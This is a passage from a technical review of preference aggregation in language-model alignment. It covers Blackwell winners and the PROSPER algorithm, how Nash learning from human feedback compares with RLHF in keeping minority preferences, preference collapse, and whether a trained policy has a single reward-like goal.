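The rest of this section uses this version. In the two-response example, let p be the probability that the policy answers A. A rival that always answers A limits the policy's win rate on accuracy to p/2, and one that always answers B limits its win rate on clarity to (1 − p)/2. The best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees 25%. For the three responses in the table, the Blackwell winner gives each a probability of one third and guarantees only 17%, because a rival can specialize in any one criterion.

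Other target sets express other compromises. For a self-driving car, one set requires a win rate of at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and another requires at least 30% on each and at least 90% in total. Bhatia and colleagues prove that every weighting of the criteria corresponds to some target set, but that some Blackwell winners don't correspond to any useful weighting.

The researchers tested the idea with five simulated driving policies. Fifty people compared the policies on five criteria, including aggressiveness, predictability and collision risk, and also said which car they would rather ride in. One policy won overall and under all nine weightings of the criteria they tried. The researchers then computed a Blackwell winner for each of two target sets and showed them to 41 new people. For one target set, 71% preferred the overall winner to the Blackwell winner, while for the other,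 66% preferred the Blackwell winner (p = 0.03). The researchers had two chances to find a Blackwell winner that people liked, which weakens the second result. A standard correction for two tests doubles its p-value to 0.06.

The driving result also may not carry over to chatbots. The mixed policies switched between driving styles every 18 steps, so people watched a blend of styles within one trip. A chatbot that mixes A and B gives each user one or the other. Its overall win rate is the average of A's and B's, so it can't be more popular than both, whereas a blended driving style can be more popular than either style alone. The reason to use a mixed policy for chatbots must therefore be fairness between criteria, or uncertainty about which criterion matters to a given user.

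Computing the target directly is also infeasible, because the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of options, though only linearly with the number of criteria.

### Why the order of moves matters

In an ordinary zero-sum game, the minimax theorem implies that a player who randomizes well loses nothing by committing to a lottery first. With several criteria, committing first can put the player at a disadvantage, as the two-response example shows.

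If the policy commits first, the rival can target its weakest criterion, and the policy can guarantee only 25%. If the rival commits first, the policy can guarantee 50% by copying it, because any policy wins exactly half the time against itself on every criterion. The theorem fails because the worst of several win rates doesn't change linearly as the rival mixes its responses. A rival that always answers B is strong on clarity and one that always answers A is strong on accuracy, but mixing the two weakens both advantages. The rival therefore benefits from seeing the policy before choosing which criterion to specialize in.

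This breaks the argument for self-play, which relied on the payoff being a single number. Suppose the current policy always answers A, so it wins half the time on both criteria against a copy of itself. Giving B some probability would raise its win rate on clarity but lower it on accuracy, so its lowest win rate would fall. Self-play therefore gives no reason to change the policy, even though a rival that answers B would beat it every time on clarity. In this example every policy is a best reply to itself, so self-play could stop at any of them.

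The theorem holds again if the opponent can randomize over pairs of a criterion and a response. In the example, the opponent would choose "accuracy, A" half the time and "clarity, B" half the time, which would hold any policy to 25%. But the two players then have different options, so one model can't simply play both sides.

### How PROSPER works

PROSPER, an algorithm from February 2026, avoids self-play by working out the best rival with a formula. The policy π commits first. Its score on a prompt is

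V(π) = the lowest value, over k and π′, of P_k(π beats π′) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The KL penalty applies only to the rival. PROSPER's target is a maximum-entropy Blackwell winner, a policy that maximizes this score averaged over prompts. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty amounts to a reward for the rival's entropy, or randomness. As τ approaches zero, the target becomes the ordinary Blackwell winner. A larger τ keeps the rival closer to responses that the reference model would plausibly give.

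Each update has four steps:

1. For each criterion, find the strongest penalized rival. The solution has the same form as the best RLHF policy: π′(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(−P_k(π beats y) / τ). The rival favors responses that the current policy struggles against.
2. Compute the policy's score on each criterion. Substituting the rival into the formula gives −τ · log Z_k, where Z_k is the average of exp(−P_k(π beats y) / τ) over responses y from the reference policy.
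3. Pick the criterion with the lowest score on this prompt. The opponent gains nothing by mixing criteria, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest part.
4. Let g(z) be the win rate of a response z against the rival on that criterion. Draw z from the current policy π_t and z′ from the reference policy, and train the model to minimize

   [(1/η) · (log(π(z)/π_t(z)) − log(π(z′)/π_t(z′))) − (g(z) − g(z′))]²

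The last step is a regression that raises the log-probability of z relative to z′ in proportion to how much better z does against the rival.

In the two-response example, suppose the current policy answers A 80% of the time, the reference policy is an even split, and τ is 0.1. The policy scores 0.47 on accuracy and 0.17 on clarity, so PROSPER picks clarity. The rival answers B more than 99% of the time. B's win rate against this rival is 0.5 higher than A's, so with a step size η of 1, A's probability falls to 71%. It falls to 60% in the next update and 47% in the one after. Accuracy is then the worst criterion, and the next update raises A's probability back to 60%. The policy moves back and forth around an even split, and smaller steps would bring it closer.

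In practice, the algorithm estimates these quantities from a few samples. For each prompt, the experiments used two responses from the current policy and two from the reference to estimate the rival and the worst criterion. Picking the lowest of several noisy estimates introduces bias, because the item with the lowest estimate on a long checklist may just have had an unlucky sample.

The guarantee is that after T updates, at least one of the T policies satisfies

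V(π*) − V(π) ≤ constant · (1/√T + √(C · ε))

where V now stands for the average over prompts and π* is a maximum-entropy Blackwell winner. The regression's average squared error is at most ε, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. C is the largest ratio between the probability that π* gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it.

The proof doesn't need the minimax theorem. Once the formulas have replaced the rival and the criterion, only the policy is left to choose, and V is concave in the policy, so training can't get stuck at a local peak. But the bound doesn't identify which of the T policies is good. C can also be very large. If π* gives 10% probability to a response that the reference gives one time in a million, C is at least 100,000, and ε would have to be below one in ten million to keep √(C · ε) under 0.1. The proof also assumes that training starts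 from a uniform distribution over all responses. No developer does this, but starting from the reference policy would mainly change the constant.

### What the experiments found

PROSPER trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, had written a separate checklist for each one. The judge, Qwen3-14B, compared responses on a five-point scale. Each pair's score was the average of ten judgments, five for each order of the two responses.

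They first checked the judge for cycles on 100 prompts held out of training. In one condition the judge gave a single verdict on the whole checklist, and in the other it judged each item separately. With enough responses per prompt, both conditions frequently produced cycles and often left no Condorcet winner. Judging items separately produced fewer cycles, which is consistent with pooling criteria causing some of them.

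Single items may also be easier to judge, which would reduce noise and therefore cycles. The measurement has no noise baseline, and having more responses raises both rates even for a judge who chooses at random. The measurement therefore supports the claim that pooling criteria contributes to cycles but doesn't show how much.

The main comparison was with RLCF, or reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. In RLCF, the judge scores each response on each item, and another model chooses weights to merge the scores into one reward. The developers re-implemented it with PROSPER's regression method. They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER, one with a joint verdict in place of separate items and one with the reference policy as a fixed rival. GPT-5 mini judged the 7-billion-parameter models on the usual benchmarks:

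| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, joint verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER improved on the starting model by about 7 points on Arena-Hard and 12 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. According to the training judge, it also won about three quarters of comparisons with the starting model and two thirds of those with RLCF. Its average score on five other benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7.

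With a control for style, the 7-point improvement on Arena-Hard shrinks to 2, about the size of the sampling error on 500 questions. The developers also used Arena-Hard to choose how much training data to filter out, so it isn't an independent test. The RLCF baseline was a re-implementation that scored 11 points lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval than a checkpoint released by RLCF's own developers. That checkpoint scored 28.1, still well below PROSPER.

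On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the version trained on a joint verdict scored slightly higher than the one trained on separate criteria (38.2 against 37.6), but the difference is too small to matter. The order reversed for the smaller model, where the joint version scored 7.4, below the untrained model's 12.8, and full PROSPER scored 20.9. Keeping the criteria separate seems to help overall, but not on every measure.

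Searching for the strongest rival matters less. With the reference policy as a fixed rival instead, the 7-billion-parameter model still got about three quarters of the gain on Arena-Hard and two thirds of the gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval. For the smaller model, the shares were over 80%. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from training on the weakest criterion and from the pairwise judge, rather than from the search for a rival, which is the part of PROSPER designed for cycles.

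Judging responses on separate criteria takes a lot of compute. For each model and pass through the data, scoring took about 50 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Generating the responses took 2 hours on the same hardware, and training took 3 hours on eight GPUs.

### What the worst criterion costs, and who writes the list

Maximizing a policy's score on its worst criterion can give a minor criterion a lot of influence. Suppose A always beats B on nine criteria, including accuracy, and B always beats A on brevity. Weighting the ten criteria equally would select A every time, but the Blackwell winner gives each answer a probability of 50%, so half the users get the less accurate answer because it is shorter. If the judge found B briefer only 60% of the time, A's probability would rise to 83%.

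In exchange, the list's length and repetitions matter less. If a checklist contains five versions of the same item, an average counts it five times, but the repetition doesn't change the lowest score.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers users who weight the objectives differently. It proves that an average objective can ignore a region of weightings that is hard to serve, while a worst-case objective protects it. For example, a policy that scores 0.9 for 95% of users and 0.2 for the rest has a better average than one that scores 0.7 for everyone, but a much lower minimum. However, a worst-case objective rewards only improvements that raise the minimum, so the policy may miss gains for some users that wouldn't hurt others.

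A compromise is to limit how much weight the opponent can put on any one criterion. Pan and colleagues use such limits to decide when a rubric supports a verdict, for instance by giving each of four criteria between 20% and 40% of the weight. In the brevity example, a cap of 40% would be enough to give A every time, since A would win at least 60% of the merged vote under any permitted weighting. PROSPER could probably use similar limits with little change. In step 3, it would have to check the extreme weightings that the limits allow instead of the single criteria.

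Separating the criteria can also overrule most people's overall opinion. Nurmi discusses Ostrogorski's paradox, which arises with only two options. The version here has five people who compare responses X and Y on three criteria:

| Person | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |

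Three of the five raters prefer X overall, but Y wins three votes to two on every criterion. Nash training on overall judgments would therefore always give X, while worst-criterion training would always give Y. Neither result is a mistake, because the two methods combine the same opinions in a different order. A developer who asks for ratings on separate criteria has already chosen the worst-criterion method.

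In PROSPER's experiments, a language model wrote the lists, so it decided which qualities could count as the worst. Letting a model do this may be fine for checking whether a reply follows an instruction. On questions of values, an item left off the list gets no protection, and adding an item can change what half the users see. Pan and colleagues argue that the people with a stake in the result should set the criteria and the permitted trade-offs.

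Even a good list of criteria leaves open whose ratings to use. In MultiPref, a dataset where four people judge each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, Pan and colleagues predicted that a person would prefer a response overall whenever it was rated at least as good as the other on all three criteria and better on one. Predictions from the person's own ratings were wrong in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, while predictions from the other three people's average ratings were wrong in 28.8%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how well the responses did on each criterion, which no choice of weights can resolve.

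## How much disagreement the trained policy keeps

People will often disagree about which response is best, whatever criteria a developer chooses. A model can keep some of that disagreement by giving different answers to the same prompt, and several researchers see this as an advantage of Nash training. But without a KL penalty, the policy mixes answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. Even then, an answer's probability can be far from the share of people who favor it.

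### A population that shifts slightly

Munos and colleagues argue for Nash training with an example of three responses and three types of people. Each type has a firm opinion about one pair of responses and chooses at random within each of the other two pairs.

| Type | Share of people | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | Prefers y₂ to y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | Prefers y₁ to y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | Prefers y₃ to y₂ |

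If ε is zero, the three types are equally common, and the majority preferences form a cycle, each winning two to one. The maximal lottery then gives each response probability 1/3. For other values of ε, it gives y₁ and y₂ probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ probability 1/3 − ε.

A reward model ranks the responses by average win rate, which is 1/2 + 3ε/8 for y₁, 1/2 − 3ε/8 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. The top response therefore depends on the sign of ε, however small ε is.

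| ε | Share of type 1 | Maximal lottery (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Policy that maximizes reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32.3% | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | Always y₁ |
| −0.01 | 34.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% | Always y₂ |

When two people in a hundred change type, the reward-trained policy switches completely to a different response, while the lottery's probabilities hardly change. Munos and colleagues consider the lottery better aligned with the diversity of preferences, since each type favors a different response and the lottery gives each of the three a probability close to a third.

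The lottery changes smoothly here, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect of a system of representation. As type 1 becomes rarer, its favorite response, y₂, gains probability, and y₃, about which type 1 has no opinion, loses it. In this example, each response's probability equals the share of people who have no opinion about it. At ε = 0.3, type 1 makes up 3% of people and its favorite gets 48%, while type 3 makes up 48% and its favorite gets 3%.

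The smoothness also depends on every majority keeping its direction, as it does in this example. Among the hundred people, it was enough for a few to change their minds to reverse a majority and remove A from the lottery.

### When the policy mixes

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives a general rule. If no two responses are tied and there is no KL penalty, the Nash policy is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The proof has two parts:

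- Suppose there is a Condorcet winner. It is then the only member of the Smith set, and a Nash policy never leaves that set, so the policy gives the Condorcet winner every time.
- Suppose a Nash policy always gives the same response, y. No other response can beat y, because a rival could then win by always giving that response. Without ties, y must beat every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, the policy therefore has to mix.

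A mixed Nash policy must include at least three responses. If it had only two, one would beat the other. A rival that always gave the stronger one would tie against that response and beat the weaker one, so it would beat the policy more than half the time.

When two camps disagree about two answers, the trained policy therefore mixes the answers only if the camps are exactly tied. The paper compares RLHF and Nash training in four situations, assuming that training reaches the optimum and the KL penalty is close to zero.

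| Majority preferences | RLHF | Nash training |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fits | The Condorcet winner every time | The Condorcet winner every time |
| No cycle, but Bradley–Terry doesn't fit | One response every time, possibly not the Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner every time |
| A cycle, but also a Condorcet winner | One response every time, possibly not the Condorcet winner | The Condorcet winner every time |
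| No Condorcet winner | One response every time | A mixture of at least three responses |

Nash training keeps more disagreement than RLHF only in the last row. According to the paper, that row should be the usual case for language models, because Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. That result depends on the small panels and other assumptions discussed earlier.

The theorem also counts each wording of an answer separately, so a mixed policy may express only one opinion. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B in any wording, and the model can word A in three ways. If majority preferences among those wordings form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, and the policy mixes the three wordings. It never gives answer B, which 30% of people prefer. Such mixtures could be common, because a language model can paraphrase an answer in many ways.

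### A 60–40 split

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and 60% of people prefer A. A is the Condorcet winner, so without a KL penalty the policy always gives A, even though 40% of people prefer B. It would still always give A if 49% preferred B.

A KL penalty changes this. If the reference policy gives each response 50%, the formula for the regularised Nash policy implies that

log(π(A) / π(B)) = (P(A beats π) − P(B beats π)) / τ

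Against an opponent that gives A, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 40%. Against one that gives B, A wins 60% and B wins 50%. A leads by ten percentage points in both cases, so it leads by ten points against any mixture of the two. The solution is therefore

π(A) = σ(0.1 / τ)

The table compares this with RLHF, assuming the reward model has learned the 60–40 split perfectly, so its scores for A and B differ by 0.405.

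| τ | A's probability, Nash training | A's probability, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 60% |
| 0.247 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 98% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The Nash policy matches the population only when τ is about 0.247. The matching value depends on the split, and it is 0.182 for a 90–10 split. No single τ therefore produces a match on every prompt, although 0.247 comes close when the majority is narrow.

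At τ = 0.1, Nash training seems to protect the minority much better than RLHF mostly because the two methods measure payoffs in different units. Koriyama and Liang use the fact that, for small differences in score, a response's win rate exceeds one half by about a quarter of the difference. The Nash payoff is therefore about four times smaller than the reward difference, so the same τ is about four times as strong a penalty. A developer who compares the two methods at equal τ could easily mistake this effect for a benefit of the game.

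The minority's share also depends on the reference policy, which rarely splits evenly between the responses. The formula multiplies the reference odds by a factor that depends on people's preferences. When people prefer A by 60 to 40 and τ = 0.247, that factor is 1.5. If the reference policy gives A 10%, the trained policy gives it 14%, and if the reference policy gives A 90%, the trained policy gives it 93%. The reference policy therefore largely determines what users see.

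*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution of the penalized game as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. This describes B's 27% at τ = 0.1 well. The policy gives B that share because dropping B would increase the penalty, and the share would be different at any other τ.

### Probabilities and first choices

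With three responses, Nash training can produce a policy that mixes responses without a penalty. The table compares the maximal lottery for the hundred people with what they want.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| People who rank it last | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Probability in the maximal lottery | 50% | 33% | 17% |

A gets the highest probability even though the fewest people rank it first. In the lottery calculation, A's share comes from the margin between B and C, which is the largest of the three. People who rank A first affect its share only through their effect on the pairwise margins.

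If each of the hundred people asked the question once, the maximal lottery would give about 31 of them their favorite response on average, 38 their second choice and 31 their last. Always giving B would give 45 people their favorite, 20 their second choice and 35 their last. Giving each response a third of the time would give 33 people their favorite, slightly more than the maximal lottery. The lottery gives more people their second choice because it gives A half the time, and 55 people rank A second.

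Adding a KL penalty does not fix this. With a uniform reference policy, A's probability stays above 31% at every τ, although only 20 people rank it first.

The data are part of the problem, because preference probabilities don't determine people's first choices. The first section described another population with the same three preference probabilities but different first choices. Any method that uses only these probabilities, including RLHF and Nash training, must produce the same policy for both populations, so it can't match the first choices of both. Methods built for proportional representation generally need more information about who holds which preferences.

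A response can even be the favorite of a third of the population and get no probability at all. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* gives a table of win rates for four responses, here called W, X, Y and Z, in which every majority is two to one:

- W beats X.
- X beats Y and Z.
- Y beats W and Z.
- Z beats W.

All four responses are in the Smith set, because W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. Yet the only maximal lottery gives W, X and Y one third each and Z nothing. Three equal groups of people with the following rankings would produce exactly these win rates:

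| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First third | Z, W, X, Y |
| Second third | X, Y, Z, W |
| Last third | Y, W, X, Z |

A third of these people rank Z first, but the trained policy never outputs Z. It outputs W a third of the time, although nobody ranks W first.

The paper nevertheless suggests that Nash training could preserve preferences for every response, because in large random examples the Smith set usually contains all of them. But the example of Z shows that a response in the Smith set can still get zero probability. The simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite also suggest that most responses would get zero probability.

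### Changing the payoff

Shi and colleagues study games whose payoff is Ψ(P(y beats z)), where Ψ is any function of the preference probability. Ordinary Nash training uses Ψ(t) = t. Assuming no ties and no KL penalty, they find exact conditions for three properties. The second and third conditions also assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency: the policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
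| Condorcet consistency, plus a mixed policy whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |
| Smith consistency: the policy gives only responses in the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2 |

The first condition is easy to meet, since Ψ doesn't have to increase with t. A preference model can get the size of every majority wrong, and the policy will still find the Condorcet winner as long as the model gets the direction of each majority right and returns 50% when it compares a response with itself. The third condition, which requires a symmetric game, is stricter. A preference model that favors whichever response comes first can violate it.

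The logarithm, Ψ(t) = log t, meets the first condition but not the other two. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with two-to-one majorities, and a fourth response, D, loses to each of them by 51 to 49. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C probability one third each. With the logarithm as the payoff, the solution always gives D, because a lopsided loss lowers the payoff more than a lopsided win raises it, and D loses only narrowly.

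The log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), meets all three conditions. Under Bradley–Terry it equals the difference between two reward scores, so Shi and colleagues see it as a natural extension of RLHF to preferences that no reward model fits.

These conditions determine which responses can appear in the policy, but not their probabilities. In the earlier example of the hundred people, plain margins, cubed margins and a count of who won each contest give three different lotteries, although all three payoffs are Smith consistent. A developer who wants the mixture to represent people would need a reason other than Smith consistency to choose one payoff over another.

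### Why no smooth payoff matches the population

Shi and colleagues also ask whether any payoff makes the policy match people's preferences exactly. When Bradley–Terry fits, they use a target that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(z)) over all responses z)

They use the term "preference matching" for reaching this target. For a 60–40 split between two responses, the target probabilities are 60% and 40%. For the transitive judge described earlier, whose weights for A, B and C were 2.25, 1.5 and 1, they are 47%, 32% and 21%. If people rank responses according to the Luce model, these are also the shares of people who rank each response first.

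No method can satisfy both preference matching and Condorcet consistency, so a developer has to choose. When Bradley–Terry fits and there are no ties, the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet-consistent policy always gives that response, while a preference-matching policy gives each response in proportion to its share of the preferences.

Giving up Condorcet consistency doesn't solve the problem, though. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff achieves preference matching for every target if it meets these assumptions:

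- The payoff for a response against itself is a constant, C.
- The payoff for y against any other response z is f(π*(y) / π*(z)), where f is a smooth function.
- C and f are the same for all targets and for any number of responses.
- The target gives every response some probability and is the only solution of the game.

The second assumption reflects what a developer can learn from comparisons. When 60% of people prefer A to B, the target ratio of A to B is 1.5. π*(A) itself also depends on the scores of all other responses, which are too many to add up.

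The proof starts from the requirement that π* be the only solution. In that case the policy must earn the same payoff against every response the opponent might give, which provides one equation for each response. Shifting a little probability between two responses must leave all these equations true. This is possible only if f(x) + x · f′(x) is constant, and therefore f(x) = a/x + b for some constants a and b. Substituting this back gives

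b = C + (n − 1) · a

where n is the number of responses. If a is not zero, b changes with n, which the assumptions forbid. If a is zero, every payoff in the game is the same, so every policy is a solution and π* is not the only one.

A payoff can work if it is allowed to depend on n, the number of possible responses. One of Shi and colleagues' examples pays n − 1 when both players give the same response, and −π*(z) / π*(y) when the policy gives y and the opponent gives z. For the 60–40 split, the policy receives 1 for matching the opponent, −2/3 for A against B, and −3/2 for B against A. A policy that gives A 60% of the time then earns zero on average against either response. For a language model, however, n is astronomically large, so the payoff for matching would be too.

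The theorem leaves open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth, or a game with a KL penalty, could work. There is also no agreed target for populations that Bradley–Terry doesn't fit, such as the hundred people.

Koriyama and Liang show that if the payoff is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry fits, the penalized game has the same solution as RLHF, which is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / τ). With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, this is exactly the preference-matching target, so the two responses in the 60–40 split get probabilities of 60% and 40%. In this case, adding the penalty produces preference matching, which no smooth payoff can achieve alone.

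This solution is hard to use because a uniform reference policy over all possible texts would produce almost only gibberish. With an ordinary reference policy, the old model's preferences multiply the new ones, as in the example where A went from 10% to only 14%. For the hundred people, the same game with a uniform reference gives A, B and C about 32%, 38% and 30%, still far from the distribution of their first choices.

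### Collapse in trained models

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a policy almost completely disregards minority preferences. In the paper's example, preferences split 51–49, and a policy that only maximizes reward always gives the majority's response. This happens even with a perfect reward model, so better data would not help.

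Adding a KL penalty prevents complete collapse in this example, but the policy inherits the reference policy's bias. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other common measures of distance between policies doesn't remove this bias. Developers can also stop training before the policy reaches its optimum. This probably explains part of why real models collapse only partially, but it doesn't correct the optimum itself.

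Real models show some evidence of collapse. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models often assign more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion. Xiao and colleagues also measured how far two RLHF-trained models were from preference matching, using the KL divergence between the trained policy and the target distribution implied by the reward model. The divergence was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 2.23 means that the model's typical response was about nine times as probable as it would be under the target. Training the same models with an objective designed for preference matching reduced the divergence to 1.57 and 0.68, which is still a substantial mismatch.

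Those experiments show that RLHF policies can be much more concentrated than their reward models imply. They took the target from a reward model rather than a survey of people. They also did not include Nash training, so they don't show whether it would do better.

The evidence on Nash training mostly concerns win rates. Munos and colleagues support their argument about diversity only with the three-type example. Wu and colleagues conclude from benchmark results that their multiplayer method captures varied human preferences better, but a model that gave everyone the same well-liked answer could get the same scores. The favorite-color experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues comes closest to measuring directly how much disagreement the policy keeps, but it uses a simulated population and one-word answers.

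A more informative test would use questions where a survey has measured how people split between two answers. If 60% of people prefer A and the reference policy gives both answers equally often, Nash training with τ = 0.1 should give A about 73% of the time. A result near 99% could mean that the judge had exaggerated the majority. If an AI judge correctly prefers A but is 99% confident, A's margin above 50% rises from 10 percentage points to 49. The formula then gives A 99.3% of the time, which cuts B's share from 27% to less than 1%.

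## Whether the trained policy has a single goal

RLHF trains the policy to maximize one thing, the reward model's score. Nash training doesn't use that score, but the regularised Nash policy has the same mathematical form as the best RLHF policy, so it also maximizes a kind of reward. This reward is a response's win rate against the policy's own responses, and it changes when the available responses change.

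### The policy as a reward maximizer

Suppose the opponent always uses the regularised Nash policy π*_τ. The other player can't affect the opponent's penalty, and so only has to maximize

sum over y of π(y) · [P(y beats π*_τ) − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the probabilities π(y) add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response. That derivative is P(y beats π*_τ) − τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − τ. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the best reply:

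π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π*_τ) / τ)

In equilibrium both players use π*_τ, so π*_τ is the best reply to itself. Substituting π*_τ into the right-hand side therefore gives π*_τ back, so this is a fixed-point equation.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that a solution exists with Brouwer's theorem, by which any continuous map from the set of policies to itself leaves at least one policy unchanged. The equation also shows why the game has only one equilibrium. If π and ρ both satisfied it, we could subtract their log-probabilities, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The result is

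KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π) = (1/τ) · sum over y and z of (π(y) − ρ(y)) · (π(z) − ρ(z)) · P(y beats z)

The right-hand side is zero because P(y beats z) and P(z beats y) sum to one and the differences π(y) − ρ(y) sum to zero. So both divergences are zero, and π and ρ are the same policy.

RLHF would produce exactly this policy from the reward r(y) = P(y beats π*_τ). For the hundred people, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, A beats the equilibrium policy 49.6% of the time, B 52.1% and C 46.9%. With these win rates as fixed rewards and the same penalty, the best RLHF policy would choose A 33% of the time, B 42% and C 25%, just as Nash training does.

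That a policy is optimal for some reward is weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. Any policy that gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce is the RLHF optimum for the reward τ · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). That includes a policy that copies people's first choices, and even one with arbitrary probabilities. It is more useful to ask whether the same reward still explains the policy when something else changes.

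Without the penalty, the reward doesn't determine the policy. The hundred people's maximal lottery ties with each of the three responses, so every response has a reward of 50%, and any policy would maximize the expected reward.

The reward also changes with the policy during training, and Swamy and colleagues call it a "policy-dependent reward model". The developer can change what counts as winning, too. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* replaces the average win rate with a measure that can give extra weight to a response's worst match-ups. The equilibrium equation has the same form, with the adjusted win rate as the reward.

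### Removing a response

With a fixed reward, the ratio between two responses depends only on those two:

π(A) / π(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

C doesn't appear in this formula, so removing C should leave the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged. The table shows whether this holds for the hundred people. Each figure is A's share of the combined probability of A and B, and the reference policy is uniform over the available responses.

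| Policy | With C available | Without C |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 60% | 100% |
| Regularised Nash policy, τ = 0.1 | 44% | 62% |
| RLHF with the Bradley–Terry scores kept fixed, τ = 0.1 | 12% | 12% |
| RLHF with the scores refitted without C, τ = 0.1 | 12% | 88% |

Both Nash policies fail the test for a fixed reward, although the preference between A and B has not changed. B loses to A but beats C by the largest margin, so it is useful only while C is available.

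The last row shows that the whole RLHF process can depend even more on the available responses. If the developer removes C from the comparisons and refits the scores, A's score moves from slightly below B's to slightly above it, and the weak penalty magnifies the change. Within a single training run, though, RLHF's reward stays fixed.

A trained network doesn't recompute the equilibrium when a response is removed. If the developer trains the regularised policy on all three responses, then adds a filter that blocks C and makes the model draw again, A's share of the A and B answers stays at 44%, as it would if the model had a fixed reward. A rival that always answers A would beat the filtered model 52.8% of the time. Raising A's share to the 62% in the table requires retraining without C.

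A developer could test whether a network itself has learned to respond to the options by listing them in the prompt and training on several different lists. Each list is then a separate game with its own equilibrium. This test would only rule out a reward that depends on the response alone. A single reward could still explain the model, because a reward model also takes the prompt as input and could score the same response differently for each list.

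Winning comparisons and maximizing a score can be different goals even when people's preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with a poor, a fair and an excellent response, whose Bradley–Terry scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. An unrestricted policy should always give the excellent response under either goal. Suppose instead that the policy must give the poor response twice as often as the excellent one. A mixture of two thirds poor and one third excellent has an average score of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 for always giving the fair response. Yet people prefer the fair response to a response drawn from the mixture 50.5% of the time. The excellent response's big lead raises the average score, but in a comparison a big win counts the same as a narrow one. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty could impose this kind of restriction in practice.

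### Two meanings of "exploitable"

In game theory, a policy is exploitable if some rival can beat it. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures how far a policy π falls short against a rival μ in the regularised game as

1/2 − P(π beats μ) + τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − τ · KL(μ ‖ π_ref)

A policy is unexploitable in this sense if the quantity is never above zero. A rival that always answers B beats the regularised policy at τ = 0.1 in 52.1% of comparisons, but it incurs a penalty of 0.11 for being far from the uniform reference. The regularised policy's penalty is only 0.002, so the quantity is about −0.09. The policy is therefore unexploitable in the game it trained on, but slightly exploitable if we count only people's votes.

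Philosophers use "exploitable" in a different sense, for an agent that someone can lead through a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus some money. They call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract and $60 less.

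An agent that always follows the majority of the hundred people has the same cycle of preferences. Suppose it starts with A:

1. It can swap A for C. 60 people prefer C, so it accepts.
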